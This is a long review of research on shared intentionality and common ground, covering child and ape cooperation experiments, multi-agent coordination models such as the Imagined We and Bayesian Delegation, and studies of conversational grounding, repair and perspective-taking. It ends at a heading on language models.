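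In a harder version, the researchers made the safe food more valuable, removed the sounds and extended the barrier so that neither partner could easily see what the other was doing. The chimpanzees then succeeded less often, while the children remained highly successful because they communicated more often and more specifically. This suggests that children communicate when they need to reach an agreement, and not just out of habit. It is weaker evidence about what apes want, because the children could speak, whereas a chimpanzee may be just as eager to hunt together but have no good way of letting its partner know.

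A look can be enough to get children to cooperate. Siposova and colleagues built a stag hunt in which a child and a puppet each rolled a marble down one of two tubes, towards either a small prize or a large one that took two marbles to knock over. The child could see that the large prize was available but didn't know whether the puppet could see it too. They weren't allowed to talk. Just before the decision, the experimenter who worked the puppet either looked at the child with wide eyes and raised eyebrows, or met the child's eyes with a neutral face and then looked past the child.

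In the first study, with 72 five-year-olds, the communicative look led children to expect cooperation, while the neutral look did not. The children may only have inferred from the communicative look that the puppet had seen the prize. In the second study, children who had received the communicative look protested when their partner then played for the small prize, in a way that implied she had done something wrong. They apparently took the look as a commitment, as Gilbert's account would allow. Some philosophers hold that only certain words or conventional acts, such as a nod, can create a promise, and they could reply that the children were mistaken.

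The first study excluded another 31 children after testing. Of these, 13 were excluded because the child broke the no-talking rule and told the experimenter what she would do, and ten because of experimenter error, including neutral looks that came out too communicative. An independent coder mostly agreed with the decisions about these errors, but the effect clearly depends on small details of the experimenter's face.

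### Do apes make commitments?

The chimpanzees in Warneken and colleagues' study never tried to bring a partner back, but other studies suggest that apes can be more sociable. In Bullinger and colleagues' stag hunt, chimpanzees that had already reached the stag sometimes urged the other to join them. This closely resembles calling a missing partner, although the caller had already given up its safe food and badly needed help. *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos* (MacLean and Hare, 2013) also describes apes engaging with a partner and an object together, which the three chimpanzees in Warneken and colleagues' study showed little interest in doing.

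The primatologist Raphaela Heesen and her colleagues argue that great apes also make joint commitments. They watched bonobos and chimpanzees interact with their own kind, instead of testing them with human partners in human games. The apes often exchanged looks and gestures before they started to groom or play together, and again before they stopped. People do much the same when they greet each other and say goodbye. The apes' exchanges before stopping also resemble the leave-taking that Gräfenhain and colleagues took as evidence of commitment in three-year-olds.

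The children's leave-taking was informative, however, because children who had made no agreement took leave less often. Without a similar comparison, an ape's parting look could be a way to coordinate the end of a session or to avoid trouble with a stronger animal. It would be better evidence of commitment if an ape objected when a partner left without the usual signals, but not when an animal that had only been sitting nearby did the same.

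Defenders of shared intentionality theory reply more generally by asking why apes haven't developed anything like human institutions and technology if they form joint agencies, make commitments and attend jointly as people do. This argument isn't decisive, because human culture may also depend on language, teaching or a long childhood. Apes could have a modest form of joint commitment and still lack the rest.

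### Two explanations of how the skills evolved

Tomasello and colleagues' interdependence hypothesis offers an explanation for the difference between humans and other apes, assuming it is real, at least in degree. The hypothesis is that early humans came to depend on foraging together, for example by hunting large animals. Those who could plan jointly, swap roles, help a partner in difficulty and share the catch acceptably ate better than those who couldn't. Planer thinks it plausible that this pressure has been at work since *Homo erectus*.

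The hypothesis does not easily explain why infants share attention with adults at around nine months, many years before they can contribute to a hunt. A rival explanation starts from childcare. Human mothers wean their children earlier than other great apes and have the next one sooner, although human children stay dependent for much longer. Mothers can hardly have done this without help, and other people do help to feed, carry and mind children, which biologists call cooperative breeding. Once care came from several adults, infants had to compete for it, and those who were good at sharing smiles and interest may have received more.

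Tomasello and the philosopher Ivan González-Cabrera combined the two ideas in 2017. In their model, cooperative breeding produced the basic skills in infants, and foraging then favoured adults who used those skills to plan and work together.

According to the model, joint attention arose when human infants combined a new wish to share feelings with an understanding of intentions that all great apes have. Planer objects that joint attention also requires thinking about what others think about one's own thoughts, and he finds little or no evidence that other apes can do this. He adds that the model only works if adults already found such infants rewarding, since an infant gains nothing by trying to share interest with someone who doesn't respond. He proposes instead that the skills first evolved in adults, for foraging, and that cooperative breeding later caused them to develop earlier in life.

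The evidence for foraging is mainly that the skills fit the task, and that children do better than chimpanzees when cooperation becomes dangerous, in experiments such as the risky stag hunt. Fit is weak evidence, because skills that are useful for hunting are useful for many other things.

Supporters of the childcare explanation can point to comparisons of birth intervals between species and to studies of present-day hunter-gatherers, among whom adults do most of the caring. Infants and toddlers also smile, share attention and communicate much more with adults than with other children. This fits the idea that the behaviour evolved to win over adults, but it could also be because adults respond more predictably and so are easier to play with.

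Among other primates, only the marmosets and tamarins of South and Central America raise their young cooperatively in this way. If cooperative breeding were enough to produce shared intentionality, these monkeys should have it too. A supporter of the combined model can reply that the monkeys lack the apes' understanding of intentions, which the model also requires. That reply is hard to test with so few species to compare. Foraging and childcare both matter in Planer's account and in the model he criticises, so the dispute is largely about which came first, and no living ape or monkey shows the stages in between.

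## Artificial agents that plan as an imagined "we"

Programmers who want several machines to work as a team face a practical version of the philosophers' puzzle, because each machine runs its own program and whatever the team shares has to exist in several places at once. In the 1990s, researchers tried to solve this by writing down in formal logic what teammates must believe and intend.

### Teamwork written as logic

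Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes defined a "joint persistent goal" in 1990. Suppose Ana and Ben are searching a park for Ana's lost dog. Under the definition, they must mutually believe that the dog is still missing and that they both want to find it. A belief is mutual if each of them holds it, believes that the other holds it, and so on. Each must also keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have found the dog, that they can't find it, or that they no longer have a reason to look. If Ana finds the dog, she takes on a new goal of making this a mutual belief, so she has to tell Ben before going home.

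Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans (1996) also covers plans that a team hasn't finished working out. If Ana and Ben cook dinner together, they must mutually believe that they have a recipe, or at least a way of settling on one. Ana doesn't need to know how Ben makes his sauce, but she must believe that he can make it and intend that he succeed. That intention gives her a reason to talk and to help. If she plans to use the only large pan, she should ask when he will need it.

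Both models explain why teammates owe each other information, but they are brittle. Mutual belief is all or nothing, and if messages can get lost, no number of confirmations will strictly establish it. The definitions are also little help in working out how Ana could tell that Ben has probably given up when she sees him drift towards the café. Finally, somebody has to write the rules and recipes by hand for each new task.

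### One mind, imagined separately

*Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead. Its Imagined We model takes up Gilbert's idea that committed partners act as a single body. Each agent infers, from what all the agents have done, what a single mind controlling them would want, and plays its part in that mind's plan. The mind is imaginary, and each agent has its own version of it. The agents work as a team once their versions agree.

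In a hunt with several possible targets, each agent repeats three steps:

1. It has a probability for each target being the joint goal, and draws one target at random according to those probabilities.
2. It works out how a single mind would move all the hunters to catch that target. It makes its own move and expects the others to make theirs.
3. It looks at what everyone did, itself included, and updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

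The update has the same form as the mother's guess about her child, but with everyone's moves in place of one person's action:

P(target | everyone's moves) ∝ P(everyone's moves | target) × P(target)

Suppose two hunters can pursue target A or target B, and at first each thinks both are equally likely to be their joint target. Each expects a hunter to step towards the joint target with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. If both step towards A, the probability of those moves is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if A is the joint target and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if B is. Each hunter's belief that A is the joint target therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

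| What the hunters do | Probability if A is the goal | Probability if B is the goal | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both step towards A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| One steps towards each | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Both step towards B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

If the hunters split, stepping towards different targets, they learn nothing about which one to pursue, and the next choice is still random. While both targets seem equally likely, the hunters have a 50% chance of stepping the same way, so they will split five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Agents that simply deferred to each other could do worse, because after a split each would switch to the other's target and they would split again.

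Once belief in A has reached 0.94, it doesn't change if one hunter steps towards B while the other steps towards A, because that split is equally likely under either goal. Both hunters would have to step towards B to bring it back to 0.5. Tang and colleagues call this stability joint commitment, but it is only part of what Gilbert meant. The hunters keep to a goal because evidence for it has accumulated. They can't object if a partner leaves, and they don't try to bring the partner back, whereas many of the toddlers did.

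### Hunting with and without a "we"

Tang and colleagues compared the model with 33 students, who played in groups of three. Each student steered a dot around a screen, trying to catch one, two or four computer-controlled stags. The stags were faster than the students' dots, so the students did best by chasing one together. Each time a student touched a stag, the whole group earned a point. The students could communicate only through their movements.

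The rival program used reward sharing. Its three hunters learned by trial and error and all received the same reward whenever one of them touched a stag, but they did not represent a joint goal. The researchers trained this program separately for each number of stags. The Imagined We hunters had learned only how to chase a single stag, and used inference to choose which one, so the two programs were identical when there was only one stag.

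The reward-sharing hunters scored lower as the number of stags increased, and the number of stags accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. The Imagined We hunters' scores did not change significantly. The students did better with four stags than with one or two. They also held on to a stag for three or more time steps in a larger share of their catches than either program did, and Imagined We came second. Nobody had asked the players for long catches, and the researchers chose this measure only after the experiment.

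Another measure was how widely each team spread its touches across the stags. With two stags, the Imagined We teams concentrated most on one of them, followed by the students and then the reward-sharing teams. With four stags, according to the written results, the reward-sharing teams concentrated most, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they were the least consistent. This may be an error in the text, but the two-stag result is safer to rely on.

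The researchers also replaced one student in the recorded games with a program. The Imagined We hunter matched the original team's choice of stags much more closely than the reward-sharing hunter did. But the recorded students couldn't react to their new partner, so the test shows only that the program could follow people.

A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025), tested the programs in live games with people. Imagined We hunters could cooperate with human players, but reward-sharing hunters could not. According to the study's project page, mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters were similar to all-human teams in both performance and the experience of playing. Each additional reward-sharing hunter made both worse. In one demonstration, two people chase the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing a different one. One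 of the people eventually gives up on the joint chase, and all three end up pursuing different prey.

Sharing rewards can also encourage free-riding. In an invented example, a catch gives each of three hunters 3 points, whether or not they all join the chase, and each hunter who joins loses 1 point. Two hunters succeed 80% of the time, and a third would raise this to 95%. By joining, the third hunter gains 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 points on average but loses 1, so it does better to stay out. Yet the team as a whole would gain 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 points, more than the 1 point lost.

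In *Sharing rewards undermines coordinated hunting*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied a group of predators chasing one prey and concluded that sharing rewards made coordination worse. Tang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the same group for the free-rider problem. A single mind in charge of all three hunters would send the third one to chase too, because it counts the whole team's gain. But the Imagined We hunters learned their chasing skills from the same reward-sharing algorithm, so they may have inherited the problem. Inferring a joint goal helps them agree on a stag but doesn't necessarily make each of them chase it.

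These experiments are good evidence that a team does better if its members look for one joint goal and infer it from what they all do. They are weaker evidence for Tang and colleagues' further claim that shared intentionality is what keeps human teams together. The Imagined We program is built to assume a joint goal and is given the candidate targets, while the reward-sharing program has to learn any advantage of converging on one target. Hunting in complementary roles may not require much understanding of other minds either. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* points out that some birds hunt this way, which casts doubt on the belief that doing so takes a large brain and some theory of mind.

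### Dividing the work

The students' improvement with four stags suggests a weakness in the model. Tang and colleagues think that once two players had a stag under control, the third may have gone after another. An Imagined We hunter can't do this, because its "we" always includes all three hunters and they all chase the same target.

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a more flexible program, Bayesian Delegation, built for a game modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Cooks in a small kitchen have to prepare a dish in as few steps as possible without communicating. Each cook infers who is doing what. If Ana and Ben have to chop a tomato and some lettuce, there are four possibilities: Ana has the tomato and Ben the lettuce, the reverse, both have the tomato, or both have the lettuce. The program gives each possibility a probability and updates it after every move,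 assuming that cooks usually make moves that help with their own sub-task. It then acts on the most likely possibility.

If that division of labour puts two cooks on the same sub-task, each imagines a single planner controlling both and carries out its own part of the plan, much as in the Imagined We. Otherwise, each works on its own sub-task and tries to keep out of the other's way. At the start, the program favours divisions of labour that would finish the available sub-tasks quickly.

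Wang and colleagues compared it with four other programs. A game ended after 100 steps if the cooks had not delivered the dish.

| Program | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks completed | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 | 96% |
| Same starting beliefs, but never updates them | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 | 92% |
| Updates, but starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 | 91% |
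| Never puts two cooks on one sub-task | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 | 67% |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 | 62% |

Cooks that never share a sub-task do badly partly because some jobs need two of them, for example when one can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife. More surprisingly, the second row shows that two cooks that never learn from each other's behaviour are only 2.3 steps slower, a difference hardly larger than its standard error. Starting with sensible expectations about who should do what saves about 15 steps. Learning from behaviour saves more with three cooks, nearly 7 steps, presumably because they can obstruct each other in more ways.

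Wang and colleagues also report that Bayesian Delegation worked better than the alternatives when paired with a different program, and that its guesses about who was doing what resembled those of people watching the game.

### Asking for what you can't easily do

In both the hunting game and the kitchen, everyone can see everything that matters, which makes silent cooperation much easier. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* notes that the chimpanzees in the stag hunt also did well without communicating as long as they could see each other. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* argues that more than two partners could not coordinate at all without communicating, especially in a hunt where many individuals are spread out. Three students did coordinate without communicating, but they could see the whole field from above.

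When one partner knows something the other can't see, conveying it through movement is slow. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* adds signals to the Imagined We. In its game, a signaller and a receiver stand on a grid with coloured shapes, and only the signaller knows which shape is the target. They earn 8 points if either of them reaches it and lose 1 point for every step. The signaller goes first and can walk to the target herself, give up, or name one of the target's features, such as "red", without losing points.

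Suppose the signaller says "red" when there are two red shapes. The square is one step from her and six from the receiver, and the circle is seven steps from her and two from him.

If she wanted the square, she could earn 8 − 1 = 7 points by walking there, compared with 8 − 6 = 2 if the receiver went, so she wouldn't have asked. If she wanted the circle, she would earn only 1 point by walking and 6 by asking. The word fits both shapes equally well, but the receiver concludes that she means the circle, because a request makes sense only if she couldn't easily do the job herself.

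The researchers compared three programs in games where asking was the best thing to do. The first reasoned about words as the rational speech act model does and let the signaller walk, but ignored the division of labour when interpreting a word. The second considered who should fetch what, but chose among the true words at random. The third, the communicating Imagined We, reasoned about both words and the division of labour. With nine shapes on the grid and every word fitting at least two of them, it earned 71.5% of the best possible score on average. The first program earned 3.7%, mostly because its signaller gave up, and the second earned 19.4%, because its receiver kept going to the wrong shape.

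The program also needed less reasoning about the other player's reasoning. With six shapes and the barrier near the receiver, its simplest version earned 77.7% of the best possible score, while the most elaborate version of the word-based program earned 50.0%. If people work similarly, they can often understand a vague request by seeing who is standing where, without many layers of such reasoning. However, both players in these simulations ran matching programs, and there were no real listeners.

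Toddlers seem to use the same logic. *Modeling Communication* describes an experiment by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) in which an adult asked 21-month-olds for one of two identical objects without making clear which. Both were equally far from the child, but one was near the adult and the other far from her. The children fetched the far object more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full. An adult with free hands could have picked up the near object herself, so she probably wanted the far one.

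Because only the adult's hands differed, a general liking for far objects doesn't explain the result. The result shows that toddlers consider what is easy for the person asking. But because either object required the same effort from the child, the experiment doesn't show whether toddlers add up the effort for both partners.

In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested the joint calculation with adults. They had first presented the study at a workshop in 2021. They analysed the choices of 21 students who played the signaller in a similar grid game with five shapes. The receiver was a simple program, but the researchers told the students it was intelligent and wanted to help.

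The researchers moved a barrier so that it lengthened either the signaller's or the receiver's route to one of the other shapes. The receiver's path to the target stayed the same, so a signaller who thought only about that path would have had no reason to signal differently. With the barrier near the receiver, the other shape became the signaller's job, and one of the target's two features then picked out the target among the shapes left to the receiver. The students named this feature 91.4% of the time when the barrier was near the receiver, compared with 77.1% when it was near them, and they decided about 30% faster when it was near the receiver.

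The effect is modest, since the students already favoured the same word when it was ambiguous. Something else about the displays must have made it attractive. In harder trials, where the students had to think about both the barrier and the alternative words, moving the barrier made no significant difference to what they said (65.4% and 62.6%), though they still answered faster. This fits the earlier finding that many adults don't take the pragmatic step in one-off word games. Yun and colleagues compared the students only with a version of the rational speech act model, which did very badly. They left a model of the joint calculation to later work, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular formula.

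### When there is no "we", or more than one

All these programs assume that the partners want the same thing. Tang and colleagues state this assumption and contrast their work with earlier models in which agents first decide whether to cooperate or compete. The assumption can mislead an agent. Suppose that in the two-target example the other hunter is not a partner and is walking to B for its own reasons. The Imagined We hunter's belief in B stays at 0.5 if it steps towards A, but jumps to 0.94 if it steps towards B. Nothing it sees can raise its belief in A, so it will end up following the stranger.

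The agent would also become more confident that they are a team, because it counts its own steps as evidence of what "we" want. Searle's walker makes the same mistake when he believes he is walking with a woman, although she hasn't noticed him.

A designer could add a third possibility, that there is no team and each hunter is equally likely to step either way. If this starts out as likely as A or B, its probability rises from 33% to 44% after one split and to 66% after three. This would help with a partner who keeps going elsewhere, but it wouldn't identify a stranger whom the agent has begun to follow, because their steps now match. To tell whether the other is a partner, the agent would have to do something that only a partner would respond to, such as stopping to see whether the other waits.

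Partners who share a goal can still imagine different plans for reaching it. Suppose Ana thinks that hunting A means both of them running at it, while Ben thinks it means that she runs at it and he cuts off its escape by moving towards B. Ana then steps towards A and Ben towards B. To Ana, one move supports A and the other supports B, so her belief in A stays at 0.5. To Ben, both moves are what the plan for A requires, so with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, his belief rises to 0.94.

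The communicating agents had a similar difficulty when they reasoned to different depths. In both programs tested, and wherever the barrier stood, the worst pair was a sophisticated signaller with a receiver who took her words literally, because she relied on inferences he didn't make. The live hunting games are more encouraging. People and Imagined We hunters did converge on the same prey, though which prey to chase was the only thing they had to agree on.

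Some robot designers build in this assumption even more firmly. *Simulation theory of mind for heterogeneous human-robot teams* describes robots that track a human teammate's progress by running a copy of the robots' own task program on that person's behalf. This requires every teammate to have a complete and identical understanding of how the steps of the task fit together, so the method would fail if a person had forgotten a step or knew a shortcut.

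Making people and machines plan alike may not be a good idea. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that these teams work better when they strengthen their shared awareness of the situation and use the differences between humans and AI, instead of copying all-human teamwork. An imagined "we" could in principle allow for these differences by planning for bodies with different senses and skills, but each partner would first have to know what the other can see and do.

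## How people in conversation establish what they share

In the grid game, the signaller who says "red" knows that her partner heard her. In real conversation, a listener may miss a word, or hear every word and think of the wrong thing, and the speaker can't see what he is thinking. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains how people cope with this.

"Grounding in Communication" (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. People need a great deal of it before they can do anything together, and they have to keep updating it as they go. They update it through grounding, in which speaker and listener try to establish that the listener has understood what was said, so that it becomes part of what they share.

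The word "mutual" raises the regress of "I know that you know" again, but the situation people are in can stop it, as it did when Ana and Ben stood looking at the heron. In a conversation, the regress can stop when one person has just said something and the other has visibly taken it in.

### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Brennan divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The speaker and listener are trying to reach the grounding criterion, the point at which both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

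How much evidence people need that they have been understood depends on what they are doing. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, whereas listeners rarely repeat gossip back word for word. Two people in the same conversation can also need different amounts of evidence, as when a father teaching his five-year-old a game keeps checking long after the boy thinks he has understood.

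Listeners commonly give evidence that they have understood by saying "uh huh" or nodding, by replying in a way that fits, or by continuing to pay attention. Although "uh huh" is itself an utterance that the speaker would have to show she had understood, Clark and Brennan argue that the exchange of evidence can end, because a fitting reply or steady attention needs no separate acceptance. An answer, for example, shows that the listener has understood the question and also moves the conversation on.

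In an invented example, Ana and Ben are packing for a camping trip, and she calls to him from the next room.

1. Ana asks, "Can you take the small bag to the car?" This is a presentation. She doesn't yet know whether Ben has heard it.
2. Ben asks, "The red one?" He has understood the request, but he can see two small bags. His question accepts most of what she said and picks out the part that isn't clear. It is also a presentation of his own.
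3. Ana answers, "No, the one with the tent pegs." Her answer shows that she has understood his question, and it presents a better description.
4. Ben says, "Got it." He accepts the description, but Ana has only his word that he is thinking of the right bag.
5. Ben carries a bag past her door, and she hears the pegs rattle. This is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what Ben thinks he has understood.

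"Got it" would probably have been enough for a bag of tent pegs, but if the bag had held their passports, Ana might have asked him to open it.

She could have avoided Ben's question by giving a fuller description at the start, but she would have had to work out which bags he could see. A rough description and a three-word question took the pair less effort. Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort is that people try to minimise their combined work in getting from a presentation to its acceptance. This helps to explain why speech is untidy. Speakers give long instructions in instalments and wait for an "okay" after each, or they try out a description with a rising tone, as if to ask whether it is clear enough.

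### How two people shorten a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how two people talk about the same unfamiliar things repeatedly. They tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the two students in each pair. Both students had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from the seven simple shapes of the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as his. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds, with the cards in a new order each time.

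| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater".

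The students may simply have got better at describing shapes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also consider whether descriptions can be shorter when there are fewer cards left to confuse. Within round 1, descriptions did shrink as cards were used up, by 4.6 words with each position the pair filled. In round 6, they shrank by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. The researchers take this to mean that the pairs were now relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. But a description of about eight words has little room to shrink, which weakens this argument.

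An earlier result is more convincing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that when Krauss and Weinheimer first used this kind of task in 1964, people shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back. If practice at describing explained the shortening, people should have done it either way.

Eight pairs is a small sample, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, a later tangram study, lists several replications. It also describes a pair who needed 54 words to place a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth.

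Once two people have settled on a label, they tend to keep it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites Brennan and Clark's 1996 finding that labels can persist even when more efficient ones are available. For example, people who had called a picture "the collie" to distinguish it from another dog often kept calling it that when "the dog" would have been enough. People also gave up labels that no longer worked, switching from "shoe" to "penny loafer" when there was more than one kind of shoe. Brennan and Clark regarded a label that two people had settled on as a pact between them about how to see the thing. A simpler explanation for the persistence of detailed labels is that speakers often give more detail than they need.

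Accepting another speaker's label for something can mean accepting their opinion of it. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice mentions a picture on the wall of a building and Bob asks if she means the street art near the station. If she says yes and carries on, she has accepted his view of the picture as art. She could instead resist it by asking whether he means "that graffiti".

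### Repair

Ben's question about the red bag began a repair, the process of noticing and fixing a misunderstanding. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted how often listeners prompt a speaker to fix something. They recorded families and friends chatting in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes.

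All 12 languages had the same three main kinds of prompt, which together made up 92% of cases on average. An open request, such as "Huh?", doesn't specify what the trouble is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", is about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", is an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, like the one Ben offered about the red bag.

Listeners generally used the most specific prompt they could, although it would have been easier for them to say "Huh?" and leave the rest to the speaker. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that open requests like "Huh?" made up 39% of prompts under ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had interfered with the original utterance. If one open request failed, the chance that the next prompt was also open fell to 17%. The prompt and the speaker's response were together only about as long as the utterance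 they repaired. Using specific prompts fits the principle of least collaborative effort, because the listener does a little extra work to save the speaker more.

The count includes only trouble that a listener noticed and mentioned, so it doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other without realising. Strangers or colleagues may also be less willing to say "Huh?" than the friends and relatives in these recordings.

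### Seeing what the other person is doing

People need to say less when they can see the work they are discussing. Poelitz and colleagues describe experiments by Kraut and colleagues (2002) in which pairs with a restricted view of a shared workspace talked more and took longer. Gergle and colleagues (2013) found that pairs who could see less asked for more clarification, confirmed more and gave more detailed descriptions. Pairs with a shared view finished 30 to 40% faster, but even a small delay in the picture removed much of this advantage.

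If a helper can see a worker pick up the right piece, the worker doesn't have to say "Got it". The helper can also see when the worker is ready for the next step. Gergle and colleagues found that these were separate benefits. Partners who saw the workspace from different angles might not be able to rely on words such as "left", but they could still see how far the task had got.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a view of the work is often more valuable for building common ground than a view of the partner. In a bicycle repair task that Fussell and colleagues studied in 2000, people did better with a helper beside them than with one connected by audio and video. Adding video didn't significantly improve on sound alone.

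### How people misjudge what they share

If common ground fully determined how people understand each other, a listener would never consider an object that the speaker can't know about. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested this with a rack of 16 slots that stood between a listener and a director, who was secretly working for the researchers. Some slots were open only on the listener's side. In one trial, both people could see two candles, and only the listener could see a third, smaller one. When the director asked the listener to move "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two they could both see.

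In the first experiment, the 20 listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials and moved it in 17%. They never reached for it when it was irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that, on average, they looked at the hidden object before the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than when the hidden one was irrelevant, although the medians differ by only 0.7 seconds.

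In the second experiment, 40 other listeners hid the objects themselves, so they almost certainly knew the director couldn't see them. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. Keysar's group ran a follow-up in 2003 in which, for example, a cassette tape was in plain view and a roll of tape was hidden. When the director asked for "the tape", adults again often failed to take his view into account.

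Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes first interpret words from their own point of view, and then use common ground to correct themselves. The correction usually worked, since listeners didn't reach for the hidden object in about four-fifths of trials. The researchers had also chosen hidden objects that fitted the director's words very well, such as the smallest candle for "small candle". The experiments therefore show how strongly people's own view can influence them, but not how often they make such mistakes in everyday conversation.

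Speakers also misjudge their partners. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Krauss and Fussell found in 1991 that speakers overestimate how much of their knowledge other people share. In their 1992 study, people talking about public figures began with minimal descriptions and used their partners' reactions to improve them. Keysar and Anne Henly titled a 2002 paper *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. According to the research project's summary on Grantome, a grant database, people think their intentions are more transparent than they are.

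If the listener has picked the wrong thing and the speaker is sure she was clear, neither has a reason to begin a repair. Suppose Ana asks for "the green bag", meaning the one with the tent, but the only green bag Ben has noticed holds the stove. He says "Got it", she is satisfied, and they discover the mistake at the campsite. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this an undetected misunderstanding.

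Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that a listener who carries on may believe she has understood when she hasn't. This probably happened a few times in their own experiment, where about a dozen of the 576 placements (2%) were wrong even though a round ended only when both students were satisfied. Some of these errors may have been mistakes in placing the cards rather than misunderstandings. The students learned of them because the researchers checked the cards, and ordinary conversations have no such check.

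People may also check more carefully that they agree on a conclusion than that they agree on the reasons for it. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe, participants planned the layout of a bank. A shared written workspace helped them remember their arguments but did not significantly affect how well they remembered their solution. The suggested explanation is that people made sure they agreed on the solution with or without the workspace, but without it they accepted arguments as long as nobody objected. They could therefore agree on a plan while having different ideas of why it was good.

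### Do listeners start from their own point of view?

*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* argues that the listeners' apparent failures in Keysar's experiments are "in fact successes". It reports a repeat of the game with a scripted director and with one who could choose his own words, which showed that the scripted instructions were uncooperative. A director who knows that some slots are hidden from him also knows that the listener may see another tape, so he should say "the cassette tape". A listener who expects this can attend less to what the director can see.

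This division of labour is sensible and resembles the card game, where the listener assumes that the speaker has chosen a helpful word. It explains why listeners might not bother to track the director's view, but it doesn't show that they were tracking it. Reaching for the hidden candle is still a mistake, because the director couldn't have meant it, whatever words he chose.

Five- and six-year-olds, whom psychologists have often described as egocentric, adapted what they said to their partner's perspective. When they listened, common ground influenced their understanding from the earliest stages. This challenges the idea that people first interpret speech egocentrically and use common ground only to correct that interpretation. Children generally have trouble with such later corrections, so if the idea were right, they should have found using common ground especially hard.

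Other results support Keysar's side. In later experiments with the same kind of game, adults made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. They therefore seem to have trouble using what another person knows, not just ignoring some of the objects.

These findings are compatible if common ground influences listeners from the start but isn't always strong enough to rule out an object that fits the words but that the speaker can't see. Keysar and colleagues allow for this, saying that people may search less among such objects. The remaining dispute is mainly about how strong the early influence is.

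### Tracking beliefs or relying on feedback

A speaker could keep a detailed record of what her partner believes and consult it before choosing her words. Or she could rely on cues that take little effort to use, such as what is in front of them both and which words worked last time, and wait to see how her partner reacts.

The tangram results fit either possibility. A director would say "the ice skater" in the sixth round whether they carefully model the matcher's beliefs or only remember that the phrase worked in the fifth. The other evidence mostly favours cues and feedback. Speakers overestimate what their partners know, listeners reach for things the speaker can't see, and people make frequent repairs, though some are due to noise. People also find it hard to reason about long chains of beliefs about beliefs, even with large bonuses for accuracy, plenty of time and help with a strategy.

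Still, people do take account of their partners' minds. Even young children consider what a partner can see. Most plausibly, people keep track of a few simple facts, such as what the other person can see and which labels they have agreed on, and rely on feedback for the rest. This should work best when replies are quick, and less well in a letter, where the reader can't immediately tell the writer that a sentence was unclear.

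If people depended on detailed models of each other, a designer imitating them would concentrate on the machine's model of its user's beliefs, such as the probabilities in the GOMA robot. If people depend mostly on feedback, the machine should give instructions in instalments, show what it has understood, and ask specific questions when something is unclear. Clark and Brennan's theory is hard to turn into a program because it doesn't specify exactly how much evidence of understanding is enough.

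A machine could combine the two approaches and perhaps keep track of more than a person can. But its model will sometimes be wrong, and its human partner will still give rough descriptions and expect the machine to ask when they aren't clear. So even a machine with a good model needs a way to ask which bag she means.

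## Whether language models build common ground with their partners

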